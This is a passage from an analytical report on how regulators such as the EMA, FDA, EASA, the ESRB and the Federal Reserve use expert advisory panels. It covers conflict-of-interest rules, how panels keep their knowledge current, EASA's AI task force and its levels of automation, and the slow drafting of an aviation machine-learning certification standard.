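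When the few people who understand a subject all have ties to industry, the agency can invite one as an "expert witness" instead of using an American-style waiver. The witness gives evidence and answers questions, including from the company, but takes no part in the panel's discussion or conclusions. The panel gets the specialist's knowledge but loses whatever they would have noticed during the discussion.

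The EMA also publishes every expert's declaration of interests and CV, and its committees' minutes record who faced which restrictions. Staff compare each new expert's declaration with the CV. According to EMA's *2025* (2026), the agency's annual report on independence, they found errors in 46 of 934 new declarations, and in 15 of those the expert had left out a recent industry role that appeared on the CV. A later check of 225 members found 23 problems, but none had let a conflicted expert into a discussion. These results call for some caution because the EMA was checking its own work. Still, the 15 omissions suggest that the FDA could learn something from experts' CVs.

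Members of EMA bodies must also tell the agency as soon as they intend to take a job with a company. Two did so in 2025, and the EMA immediately excluded them from all its work. The rule stops members from advising once they have decided to leave for industry, though a company can still reward a member later.

### How the courts moved the line

The agency had to rewrite its policy after disputes over two drugs that the EU had refused to authorise. One was Aplidin, a treatment for a bone marrow cancer made by the Spanish company PharmaMar. A lower EU court annulled the refusal in 2020 because two of the experts worked for a university hospital. The hospital controlled a cell therapy centre that met the definition of a pharmaceutical company, and the court treated the hospital as one too. The higher court overturned this ruling in June 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European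 Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the assessment* (2023), the judges worried that excluding everyone at such hospitals could create a shortage of experts, especially on rare diseases and advanced therapies.

The other was Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence made by D & A Pharma. In March 2024 the same court annulled the refusal of the drug because one member of the expert group had a conflict of interest. *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, states that the company need not prove that the expert was actually biased. The agency must rule out legitimate doubt about bias.

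The judges were concerned that a researcher who leads trials for one company may help it by voting against a competitor's drug, even if the researcher has no tie to the applicant. This is the opposite of the bias that Pham-Kanter's study found, which was in favour of a sponsor. The court also faulted the EMA for convening an ad hoc group when the company had asked for the agency's existing advisory group on psychiatry. Companies that request a re-examination in good time and with proper reasons can now insist on the existing group.

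The Hopveus ruling then changed the outcome for Aplidin. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 28.6.2024 revoking Decision C(2018) 4831 (final)* (2024) withdrew the Commission's refusal of the drug because one of the experts had helped to develop a rival product, although the EMA's rules at the time had allowed that expert to take part. The agency had to reopen the assessment from the point where the irregularity occurred.

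PharmaMar withdrew its application in July 2025, almost nine years after filing it, citing a change in marketing strategy. According to EMA's *Aplidin*, the agency was still recommending refusal at that point. In the main trial, with 255 patients, the drug had delayed the disease by only about a month and had caused more severe side effects. Given those results, the decision that was undone because of one expert's tie may well have been right.

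The revised policy closes this gap by barring an expert with a current interest in a drug from advising on any other drug for the same condition, and by extending the stricter treatment to investigators in company trials and members of ad hoc groups.

### What strictness costs

The agency consulted the public on the draft for a month in late 2024. EMA's *Revised rules on handling of competing interests published* reports 35 comments and no major changes afterwards. EPF (2024), a European patients' forum, welcomed the three-year period but asked for proportionate limits on patient representatives. After the rules took effect, EFA (2025), another patients' organisation, warned that they could shut out people who are few in number and have also advised companies on what patients need. The industry federation EFPIA made a similar point about scientists. Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest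 Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reports that EFPIA feared strict readings would worsen "significant workforce challenges" as research grows more specialised. EFPIA's members benefit when their advisers can also sit on panels, but the Court of Justice had made much the same point.

So far the visible loss of expertise is small. The EMA listed 5,276 experts at the end of 2025. Only four members of its committees and other groups held an interest that the new policy made incompatible with membership, and all four gave it up to stay. But this count covers only people who were already serving, so it leaves out anyone who declined a nomination because of the rules. It also does not measure how often the best specialist on a rare disease had to sit out a discussion. The agency seems to recognise these gaps, because it plans to monitor its use of expert witnesses and its access to expertise.

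Fields also differ in how many experts they have without ties to industry. On the EMA's main committee for human medicines, one of 64 chairs, members and alternates had declared a direct interest by the end of 2025. On the expert panels for medical devices, which the agency runs under a separate policy, 51 of 186 experts (27%) had declared one. A rule excluding people with direct interests would remove almost nobody from the medicines committee but could empty several of the device panels. Advanced AI may have even fewer independent experts.

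The FDA's experience suggests that relaxing conflict-of-interest rules does not by itself bring experts with industry ties back onto panels. In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant to advisers with conflicts, and it tightened the cap each year until lifting it in 2012. According to GAO, no more than about 4% of meeting participants had waivers in any fiscal year from 2015 to 2024. The FDA may have found enough experts without conflicts, or it may have decided that waivers were no longer worth the criticism.

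## How do panels keep their technical knowledge current?

An expert can pass every conflict-of-interest check and still have outdated knowledge. Most of the panels described so far appoint members for two to four years, and in that time a technology that hardly mattered when they joined can become the agency's main concern. To keep up, some regulators bring in a specialist for a single meeting, and others assign members to work with staff on one topic for a year or more. A general panel can also write a long study of a technology, and a few regulators have created a separate committee dedicated to one technology.

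### Borrowing a specialist

The FDA's cancer drug committee judges treatments for many diseases, and a leading expert on leukaemia may know little about current trials in bladder cancer. The agency can hardly appoint a permanent member for every disease, so it adds temporary members who know the subject on the agenda. The opioid committees also relied heavily on temporary members. They can fill in for people who step aside over a conflict of interest, which happens more often on the cancer committee than elsewhere.

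Temporary members bring current knowledge, provided the agency can recruit them in time. In May 2025 the FDA's cancer committee met to discuss four drug applications. According to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, an agency insider described the session as "absolute chaos", partly because a hiring freeze had stopped the FDA from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases. A staff freeze could well prevent this recruitment, because outside experts on FDA committees usually serve as special government employees, so even someone who comes for a day may count as a hire.

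The story comes from one unnamed insider and doesn't show that any vote would have gone differently, but it is consistent with that spring's dismissal of most of the staff who organised the meetings. If the insider is right, a committee can lose much of its expertise while all its permanent seats stay full.

Temporary members also join only to answer a question the agency has already asked, so they are unlikely to warn it about a technology for which no company has yet filed an application.

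### A year at a time

EASA's Scientific Committee has more room to look ahead. According to its first annual report, published in 2023, the committee works in one-year cycles. At the start of each cycle, agency representatives and the committee's chair discuss what the agency needs and which members could help. At a full meeting, the agency proposes topics, members may add their own, and together they settle on two to four. Each topic goes to a task force, a small group of members with its own chair and an EASA staff contact who supplies material and brings in colleagues. At the end of the year, the task forces write up their results and recommend next steps.

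The AI task force began in March 2022 with three members and four EASA staff. After a first meeting, it held five online workshops of two or three hours each. By 2024 it had five members and seven staff, and it held eight two-hour meetings and 19 workshops of one to three hours, a total of 35 to 73 hours. A committee that met only in full session three times a year could not manage that much.

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. The table combines the summary in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), written for a conference of aviation authorities, with the finer categories that Hecker and colleagues use.

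| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with gathering information, analysis or decisions | Decides |
| 2A | Decides or acts automatically, in cooperation with a person | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | As 2A, but as a closer partner that can hold a two-way exchange | Oversees and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Safeguards the operation, often remotely |
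| 3B | Decides and acts | Has no active part during operation |

When the task force started, EASA had published guidance only for Level 1 and wanted help with Level 2. The agency's definition of Level 2 required a person to monitor "every decision and action" of the system. The task force thought this was unrealistic because it would have cancelled much of the benefit of the automation, so EASA removed the word "every". Members also pressed for splitting the level in two, because they saw a large gap between ordinary automation and an assistant that can talk with a pilot, which airlines would probably need if they ever want to fly with one pilot instead of two. That discussion led directly to the split into 2A and 2B.

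The group then needed an example to test the guidance on and could not find a suitable one in industry, so it invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for single-pilot aircraft. Proxima follows what the pilot is doing, estimates the pilot's workload, notices if the pilot is incapacitated and adjusts its help accordingly. Members also drafted a principle that systems using spoken language should be able to confirm how they have understood the pilot and warn of a possible misunderstanding.

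EASA published its guidance for Levels 1 and 2, the second issue of its Concept Paper, in March 2024. It includes a chapter on human-AI teaming and the Proxima case. Most of the evidence for the committee's influence comes from annual reports that members and staff wrote together, and both had reason to present the work as useful. Here, though, readers can check the claim against the published guidance, which supports it. The guidance is not a rule, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives that does not yet amount to definitive or detailed guidance.

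In 2023 the task force began work on Level 3 and, according to EASA, helped to prepare a survey of aviation professionals on the ethics of AI. Respondents worried most about data protection, accountability, safety and the limits of AI performance, and EASA reports that they also worried about losing their own skills if AI took over tasks. The task force had advised on the ethics objectives in the 2024 guidance. Under one of these, companies should assess the risk of de-skilling and plan training to reduce it.

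### Can software do the overseeing?

The hardest question EASA has put to the task force is about human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Systems at Levels 1 and 2 easily meet this requirement because a person is present and can override them. At Level 3A, the person may be watching a fleet of drones from a distance, and it is unclear what effective oversight means. At Level 3B, which could include drones delivering parcels over a city, nobody is directly involved in the operation.

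The task force worked on an "operational oversight system" that would monitor the main system. In the design Hecker and colleagues describe, it assesses the situation independently, using the main system's inputs and additional information, so that it doesn't simply repeat the main system's mistakes. It overrides the main system when something goes wrong within the conditions it can handle. For other problems, it alerts a human operator and provides enough information for them to take over.

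The group interviewed three pilots and a flight test engineer about two cases to find out which of a pilot's mental tasks such a system could perform. The first was an aircraft that taxis by itself, a project on which Boeing was working with EASA. Many of the pilot's tasks when taxiing looked simple enough to hand over, but anticipating trouble from experience and faint signals did not. The second was a digital assistant for helicopter flights to offshore platforms. This operation was more complex, yet the pilot's account suggested that software could imitate much of the monitoring. Four interviews are thin evidence for either conclusion, especially as three of the four people worked for EASA, but they are a reasonable way to find out what to study next.

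In September 2024 Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, made the legal argument in a position paper that the task force reviewed and supported. The third paragraph of Article 14 allows providers to build oversight measures into a system and requires the measures to be proportionate to the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. Soudain infers that an independent monitoring system can act as a proxy for human oversight during operation, as long as people fully oversee the design, validation and testing beforehand.

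The argument is weakest on the article's first paragraph, which calls for oversight by "natural persons" during the period of use. Human scrutiny at the design stage doesn't obviously meet that requirement, and monitoring software is not a natural person. The argument also depends on reading the law's "level of autonomy" as "level of automation". Soudain may still be right that the Act's wording would otherwise rule out useful drones that are at least as safe as supervised ones. EASA evidently did not consider the matter settled, because it asked the European Commission to endorse the paper.

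The task force's members came from fields such as aerospace engineering, intelligent systems and transport, so their view on whether an independent monitor could work deserves weight, but they had no special authority on whether the law permits one. They also worked closely with the agency. Soudain was EASA's contact on the task force that reviewed his paper, and Alain Leroy, the agency's chief engineer, co-edited the committee's annual report and approved the 2024 guidance. This closeness is probably why EASA added the advice to its texts so quickly, but it also makes the committee unlikely to be the agency's harshest critic.

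The effect of the advice on oversight is less clear than that of the advice on Level 2. According to EASA, the committee's report for 2025 credits the task force with advancing concepts of human oversight and supporting the next issue of the guidance. Frances Brazier, a member of the task force since 2022, was due to discuss oversight of Level 3 systems with engineers from Boeing, Airbus and Rolls-Royce at the agency's AI conference that August, according to the agenda (EASA, 2025). In June 2026 the agency released a draft third issue and asked for comments by 12 August. *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment* (EASA, 2026) confirms that the draft covers operations in which the human is remote or absent, but does not indicate whether the Commission accepted Soudain's reading of the law. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still listed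 who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question authorities should ask.

The binding rules are further behind. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The committee had finished its first round of advice on Level 2 three years earlier.

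### Looking for what nobody has asked about

Agencies use the term horizon scanning for the search for developments that may matter in several years. The mandate of EASA's committee includes this work, and the best example comes from its climate task force, which reviewed research on hail in 2022 and found no studies of trends in hail at the heights where aircraft fly. Researchers had mostly studied hail on the ground, because it damages crops and buildings there. Hail can melt as it falls, so the ground figures may understate the hail that aircraft meet.

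The task force found a similar mismatch in timescales. Climate researchers often prefer projections for the end of the century, when changes are large enough to be statistically significant. A large aircraft has an economic life of about 30 years, so EASA needs projections for the middle of the century. The task force advised EASA to tell scientists and research funders what it needed. An agency's own staff could miss this gap even after reading every paper on hail, because the problem was a lack of relevant papers.

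The AI task force did something comparable in 2024, when Marianna Jacyna of Warsaw University of Technology reviewed an American framework for rating the autonomy of unmanned vehicles. EASA was interested in how the framework scores the complexity of a mission and its surroundings. Jacyna thought it was a sound foundation, but its main documents date from 2005 to 2008, and she found that it did not account for advances in AI and depended heavily on its users' judgement.

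EASA has also tried to learn earlier what universities are working on. The committee helped to set up a conference for doctoral students in 2023, and in 2024 it designed an online network of academics with special interest groups on new topics. The network would have cost an estimated €130,000 to €290,000 to develop and required at least half a post at EASA to run. The agency's managers preferred to explore joining an existing network for research on air traffic management. By the end of 2025 the agency could report closer cooperation with that network's parent body, but no new knowledge gained from it.

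The committee worked on the same three themes from 2022 to 2025, although its yearly cycle should make it easy to change subjects. Its first report named the management of air traffic to and from space as a possible new area, but no task force followed. The 2025 report suggests quantum technologies. Staying with AI for four years clearly helped, because Level 3 questions built on Level 2 answers. But the same few members do all the work, so taking up a new topic means dropping one that is going well. A committee of ten cannot study many subjects in depth, and EASA's has mostly studied a few closely instead of following many lightly.

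### One study of AI in finance

The ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee addressed AI in a single report, published in December 2025. Its members are chosen mainly for their knowledge of finance, and they approached AI from that perspective. *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (ESRB, 2025) credits the committee as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much of the drafting its members did and how much the ESRB's staff did. EASA's annual reports are clearer on this because they list both members and staff as authors.

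The committee began with the main sources of systemic risk, all of which are older than modern AI. Two of these are liquidity mismatch, as when a bank owes money on demand but has lent it out for years, and common exposure, where many firms hold the same assets and lose money together. The others are links that spread one firm's trouble to others, dependence on a service that nobody else can provide, and leverage, or investing with borrowed money. The committee then examined how 11 features of AI interact with these sources of risk.

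It concluded that five of the features might significantly amplify systemic risk:

- a concentrated market that newcomers find hard to enter
- uniform models
- the difficulty of monitoring AI
- excessive reliance and trust
- speed

The models could add to the older risks. If many banks rely on similar models, they may all try to sell the same assets at once, and supervisors have less time to step in if the models act quickly. If only a few companies supply the models, a failure at one could affect much of the financial system.

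The committee recommended competition and consumer protection policies and changes to financial regulation. It suggested adjusting the capital and liquid assets that firms must hold, and supervising firms more closely. It also proposed requirements on "level of sophistication" and "skin-in-the-game" requirements, which generally make those who take a risk bear part of the loss.

This approach suits generalists. AI models change every few months, but the reasons why banks fail change slowly, so a committee that starts from those reasons doesn't need to follow every new release. Its analysis should therefore stay useful longer than a review of particular products would, but its conclusions stay general. A supervisor who reads that AI "might significantly amplify" certain risks learns where to look for trouble but not how likely it is.

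The ESRB also says there may be fewer episodes of financial instability if authorities keep pace with the development of AI. Supervisors can learn from an occasional report what to watch for, but they will need another source of knowledge to keep up with the technology from month to month.

### A committee for one technology

A 2007 EU regulation gave the European Medicines Agency a Committee for Advanced Therapies to assess treatments that use genes, cells or engineered tissue. The committee drafts an opinion on the quality, safety and efficacy of each product. The agency's main committee for human medicines then adopts the final opinion, and must explain its scientific reasons if it departs from the draft. The regulation lists fields that the specialist committee's members should cover between them, including gene therapy, tissue engineering, surgery and ethics, and reserves seats for doctors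 and patients' associations. Some members also sit on the main committee, which keeps the specialists in contact with the generalists who decide whether to accept their advice.

Reviewing applications does much to keep these members up to date. Each one contains detailed company data that no outsider has seen, and the committee must review every application.

In 2023, as part of a wider reform of medicines law, the European Commission proposed cutting the EMA's committees for human medicines to two, the main committee and the one for drug safety. Working parties and a pool of experts would take over the specialist committees' work. There is a good case for this, since one product can pass through several committees, and each adds meetings, paperwork and possible disagreement. A working party could include the same specialists, but it would probably have less standing to disagree with the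 main committee. The main committee must currently explain any disagreement with the specialists' draft, which makes the draft hard to ignore.

The FDA moved in the other direction and announced a Digital Health Advisory Committee in 2023. The committee covers artificial intelligence, wearable devices and software that treats patients, which can come before any of the agency's existing device panels. Those panels mostly follow medical specialties such as cardiology. A heart specialist and an eye specialist may both have to judge software that learns from data, and neither may know much about how such software fails. A committee on the technology can examine those failures once for all the panels. Unlike the European committee, it has no automatic role in each application. The FDA decides when to consult it, and long gaps between meetings would leave members to keep up on their own.

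### Specialists or a pool?

In these cases, no specialist committee considered the same question as a general committee with a pool of experts, so there is no direct test of which works better. The evidence for specialist committees is mostly about continuity. Three members of the AI task force served from its first year to at least its third, by which time they were advising on systems that its first year's work had not covered. A standing group also offers some protection against the use of a hand-picked one. Since the Hopveus ruling, a company that asks the EMA for a re-examination can generally insist on the existing group.

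Specialist committees can also meet too rarely to justify their cost, and the FDA abolished its arthritis committee for that reason. A narrow field may have few experts without industry ties, and people who have built careers on a technology may be inclined to favor it.

A pool of experts can cover more fields than committees can, and no set of committees could seat every field covered by the EMA's thousands of listed experts. But the agency chooses whom to call, so it has to know which expertise it needs. A pool therefore suits questions about a specific product, such as whether a drug for one cancer works. It is a poor way to find gaps in research, such as a lack of studies on hail at cruising height, because the agency would not think to call the relevant expert.

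The FDA already adds temporary members to its permanent committees. If the account of the May 2025 meeting is accurate, the failure was in recruitment. An agency that relies on borrowed experts could reduce that risk by clearing a list of them in advance, much as the ESRB keeps a reserve list of candidates for vacant seats.

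## How do panels learn what companies know, and how long do they take to act on it?

Even a panel with the right specialists can only judge the evidence it sees. Drug regulators can demand a company's evidence as a condition of approval. Aviation regulators learn much of what companies know by sitting on committees with their engineers. The Federal Reserve built the models that its advisers help to check, so it decides what to show them.

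### What a drug company has to hand over

To get a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, a company must submit full reports of the studies it ran on whether the drug is safe and works. Regulators don't have to seek out these reports, because a company that withheld them could not sell the drug.

Before an FDA committee discusses an application, its members receive two accounts of the same evidence. The company writes one to make its case. FDA reviewers write the other after months with the data, and they can rerun the company's analyses to check the results. Members then question both sides at the meeting. The FDA's review helps them find weaknesses in a trial, which is useful because they have other jobs and meet for only a day or two.

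The application also sets the timetable. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year, so a committee has to advise it before then. In Europe, PharmaMar applied for approval of Aplidin in 2016 and was first refused in 2018. The long court dispute that followed was about who was fit to judge the trial results, not about missing data.

This arrangement also leaves gaps, because the company designs the trials, usually after talking to the regulator, and a panel gets evidence only on the questions those trials were designed to answer. The company may also have worked on a new kind of treatment for a decade before a panel sees it. A regulator that relied on applications alone would learn about each technology from whichever company finished first.

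### Engineers who write the standard

Aviation regulators also demand evidence before they certify an aircraft. To decide what counts as evidence, they rely heavily on standards that industry and regulators write together. The FAA and EASA, for example, both accept the same standard for aircraft software, called DO-178C in the US and ED-12C in Europe.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that that standard does not suit machine learning. Engineers write requirements for ordinary software and then write code to meet them, so an inspector can trace each piece of code to a requirement. A neural network learns its behaviour from training data and stores it in numerical weights, which nobody can match to requirements one by one.

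The usual check on testing also fails for neural networks. Engineers measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code could hide a fault. But every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

In 2019 two standards organisations set up a joint committee to fill the gap. SAE International, an engineering body with American roots, calls it G-34. EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment, calls it WG-114. The committee is not strictly an advisory panel, because no regulator appointed it, but regulators take part and hope to use what it produces. In a conference talk, *EUROCAE WG114*, three of its leaders, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), counted more than 500 engineers, researchers and AI scientists on the committee, including people from aircraft and engine makers,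 airlines, NASA, and the aviation authorities of the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the two chairs work for Airbus and Thales, which will have to meet the standard themselves.

Gabreau and colleagues described a five-step plan. The group would first define a general life cycle for a machine learning model, from collecting data to checking the trained model. It would then list the points where a mistake could enter, such as a batch of wrongly labelled images, and work out the worst effect each mistake could credibly have. If that effect involved safety, the group would write an objective to prevent or catch the mistake, with stricter objectives for more critical systems. Finally, it would turn this work into the text of a standard, now known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE.

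Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the draft fits machine learning into existing practice. Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, working down one side from the aircraft's requirements to individual parts, then up the other as they test the parts and finally the whole. The draft adds a second V for defining, training and verifying the model, and the two together make a W. Engineers train a model on powerful computers and then move it to the much smaller ones on board, where it may behave slightly differently. Testing each piece of software or hardware separately would miss this, so the draft requires a check on the assembled system where the two Vs join.

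### What the first issue covers

Committee members presented SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) to the FAA. The draft applies to equipment on crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems on the ground. It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with the right answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It therefore excludes systems that keep adapting in flight and those trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

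The draft also limits how much can depend on the model. Aviation grades software from A to E by how bad a failure would be, with A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The first issue covers nothing more critical than level C or the equivalent grades for ground systems. Engineers must assess the hazards before they start, and they can't use the standard for software graded A or B. The first issue also excludes human factors and information security, although the committee has set up subgroups on both.

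The standard is better suited to a camera system that helps a pilot spot a runway than to one that lands the aircraft on its own. It describes its approach as incremental and cautious.

### A deadline that kept moving

According to EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the committee's first job was to compare existing standards with machine learning and publish a statement of concerns within six months. EUROCAE dates its version to 31 December 2020, and SAE International issued the same document in April 2021 as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. This first step took well over a year.

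The next documents were delayed even longer. In February 2021 the committee planned to publish a taxonomy and a set of use cases that year. SAE International published the taxonomy, *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), in December 2024. It is 25 pages long and, by design, contains no guidance or objectives. EUROCAE now expects the use cases, which should show engineers how to apply the standard, in June 2027.

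The standard was due in 2022, and a second issue on other kinds of AI was due in 2024. SAE Update (2024) reports that the committee was still consolidating draft 5B in December 2023, when it held its 24th full meeting, in Brazil, with about 40 people in person and more than 100 online. The draft was by then firm enough for *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) to follow parts of its workflow. That paper gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date of the first public version.

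SAE's first ballot on the text closed in April 2025 and brought in about 1,800 comments. On 1 August EUROCAE opened the draft to anyone who registered, members or not, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gave them until mid-September to reply. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. The expected publication date moved each time:

| When | Expected date of first issue | Source |
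|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2022 | Gabreau and colleagues |
| June 2024 | April to June 2025 | *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* |
| Mid-2025 | 31 December 2025 | EUROCAE |
| August 2025 | June 2026 | SAE International and EUROCAE |
| 2026 | July to September 2026 | EUROCAE |
| October 2026 | 31 December 2026 | EUROCAE |

In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft. Engineers outside the committee had started to cite it; *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), for example, cites it as unpublished. Since mid-2024 the expected publication date has never been more than about a year away, and a regulator who planned around any of those dates would have found that the standard wasn't ready.

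After a standard is published, regulators still have to accept it. EUROCAE's group on hybrid-electric propulsion, which also began in 2019, published guidance on engine endurance in early 2024. About ten months later, EASA put that guidance forward as an acceptable way to comply. If the machine learning standard appears at the end of 2026 and EASA takes as long to recognise it, that will happen in late 2027, more than eight years after the committee began.

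### Why it took so long

The committee had little existing guidance it could copy. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared seven standards and guidelines from aviation, cars and general industry with the committee's intended objectives. Only three covered more than half of those objectives. Because the comparison used the committee's own list, existing standards were bound to fall short to some extent. Even so, the committee clearly couldn't adopt a car standard with only changes in wording.

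Some of the science was missing as well. In its guidance, EASA asks companies to quantify how well their models will perform on new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the MLEAP research project was still investigating practical ways to do this. A committee will struggle to specify how engineers should prove something while researchers disagree about whether it can be proved.

The need for consensus also slowed the work. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) warned that the formal process "may take many years", as it had for DO-178C. SAE Update reports that the committee has spent the last few years resolving "conflicting views", and it calls the planned first issue a "minimum viable product". Two organisations had to approve the same text through separate procedures, and the experts who wrote it gave their time alongside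 other jobs.

The regulators also wanted different things, which may have been the hardest part. EASA prefers to settle the guidance before approving products, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual products and standardise later. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA mainly worried that the new standard might not arrive in time to support its own rules. EASA also insisted that the standard keep covering both aircraft and ground systems.

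The FAA had a more fundamental concern, that the draft focused too much on how a company develops a model and too little on how the finished model performs. It wanted applicants to set requirements for six measurable properties, including the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the conditions the model will encounter. Applicants would then show that the installed system meets those requirements. For a tool that suggests cruising altitudes, sensitivity would mean how much the suggested altitude changes when the aircraft's recorded weight is slightly wrong.

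Both agencies have a point. Good process catches mistakes that no test triggers, but a team can follow every step and still end up with a poor model. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, mostly want the agencies to agree, because otherwise a manufacturer may have to certify the same system twice. Their employers would probably benefit more from a standard that both agencies accept than from the best possible standard accepted by only one.

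The members couldn't agree on initial guidance for levels A and B, so the first issue stops at C. Leaving out the hardest cases was a sensible way to finish something, but it would have been better to do so in 2022.

Seven years is slow for aviation guidance but not extraordinary. EUROCAE's guidance on electronic hardware dates from 2000. A group formed in 2024 is revising it and expects to publish in 2028, and revisions of three of the software documents are due in 2029 and 2030. If revising an existing text takes four years, a new one on an unfamiliar subject could well take seven. The wait usually does little harm because aircraft stay in service for decades. It does more harm with machine learning, where the first edition will cover techniques that were already well established when the committee first met.

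### Learning from one product at a time

The FAA's approach produced an answer sooner, but to a much narrower question. Collins Aerospace wanted to recommend cruising altitudes with a small neural network instead of an algorithm that needed far more computing. Collins and the FAA chose this tool as a low-risk trial. It is rated level D because the pilot always decides whether to follow its suggestions.

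Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network, the conditions it would work in, the training data and how it was collected, the training procedure, and the test results. The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", the document it uses for novel certification questions. The FAA did not treat the network more leniently for being a small part of a larger system. It began looking at machine learning in about 2021 and had agreed on a method with Collins by 2025.

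Darren Cofer of Collins is one of the paper's three authors, so this account of success comes partly from the applicant. But the case shows why an application is a better source of information than a committee. Collins had to describe its training data to get what it wanted, while a Collins engineer on the joint committee could discuss training data in general without describing the company's own.

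The agreement with Collins covers only one altitude adviser, however. Another company with a camera that looks for obstacles would have to argue most of its case from the beginning. The FAA accepts this because it wants to see what evidence companies can produce for real products before it writes general rules. If it handled dozens of applicants this way, its staff would have to negotiate a separate standard with each.

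### What it costs to depend on the industry

EASA has already had to work around the delay. When it proposed its first detailed AI specifications in November 2025, it referred to a draft that the committee had not finished. EASA needs the specifications to meet its obligations under the EU's AI Act, and it can't control how fast the committee's 500 volunteers work. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation, so the general standard may no longer match the rules it was meant to support.

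In the meantime EASA has kept issuing its own guidance, partly with advice from its Scientific Committee. In 2026 it released a draft third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The joint committee doesn't expect to publish even its gap analysis on reinforcement learning until June 2027.

On this subject, a regulator working with a small group of academics is ahead of the industry's own engineers. The comparison slightly favours EASA, because its guidance leaves more open than a standard can, EASA could publish it without waiting for others to agree, and it could draw on ideas it shared with the joint committee. Members of the committee have in turn matched their objectives to EASA's one by one, and neither group would have got as far without the other.

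The scope of this standard gives little support to the more familiar worry that companies will write themselves easy rules. Aircraft makers stand to gain from using machine learning in critical systems, but the committee they lead has excluded the two most critical levels. EASA had said that it would not accept such systems yet, though, so the companies had little to gain by pushing.

The industry's influence, if it shows anywhere, may show in the emphasis on process that bothers the FAA. A company can comply with a process requirement by documenting its work, but its product can fail a measured limit on errors. This is a guess about motives, and there is also an innocent explanation. Aviation has for decades judged software largely by how engineers develop it, and people who have spent careers under one system tend to extend it. A regulator that takes part in the drafting can push back,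 as the FAA has done, but only on matters it knows about.

The committee depends on engineers to tell it what companies know. No law obliges a company on the committee to describe a model that failed or a dataset that turned out to be biased, and its rivals would hear anything it disclosed. Regulators learn a lot about how the industry thinks engineers should develop these systems, but less about how any particular company does it until that company applies for approval.

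### Academics who check the Fed's checks

The Federal Reserve's Model Validation Council advises on the models the Fed uses for the stress tests that Congress required after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans and investments, and the Fed runs the data through its own models. Fed staff assess how good the models are, and the council advises on that assessment, so its members are three steps removed from a bank's records.

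The Fed's advisers get less information than an FDA committee does. FDA advisers hear from both the company and the agency, which often disagree in front of them. The Fed's advisers depend on the institution whose work they are reviewing, and no bank is there to point out what the staff may have missed. If the Fed shows a finance professor its model, she may well spot an error without help, but she can't review a model she hasn't seen.

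The Federal Reserve is exempt from the American law on advisory committees, and its public page on the council includes no agendas, no advice and no replies from the Fed. Outsiders therefore can't learn from the page which models the council examined, how long it took, or whether the Fed changed anything afterwards.

The Fed has a good reason to keep details of its models secret. A bank that knew exactly how they worked could arrange its investments to look safe in the test without being any safer. That reason doesn't apply to a short yearly statement that the council had reviewed the checks on, say, credit card losses and found them weak. The Fed set up the council partly to strengthen confidence in the programme's integrity, and unpublished advice can't do much for confidence outside the Fed.

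The council may still be useful. Academics can tell the staff in private that a method is outdated, and staff who don't have to defend themselves in public may be more willing to listen. The Fed also has a reason to show members the information they need, since it asked for their help. If it lost that reason, members would have no legal power to demand the information and no published record to cite.

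### Access and speed side by side

| Arrangement | Who holds the information | What compels its release | From question to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA and EMA panels on new drugs | The drug company | The law, since a company can't get approval without submitting its data | Usually a day or two for an FDA panel; about two years to the first refusal of Aplidin |
| Joint committee on machine learning in aviation (G-34/WG-114) | Companies developing the systems | Nothing | More than seven years, with the standard still a draft in October 2026 |
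| FAA agreement on Collins's altitude adviser | Collins | The company's need for approval | About four years at most, counting from the FAA's first work on machine learning |
| Model Validation Council | The Federal Reserve | Nothing outside the Fed | No public record on the council's page |

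## Does the advice change decisions, and what happens when a regulator stops asking for it?

Even a well-chosen, well-informed panel achieves little if officials ignore it. The FDA's drug committees provide the best evidence on whether officials follow advice, because researchers can compare the committees' votes with the agency's later decisions.

### How often the FDA follows a vote

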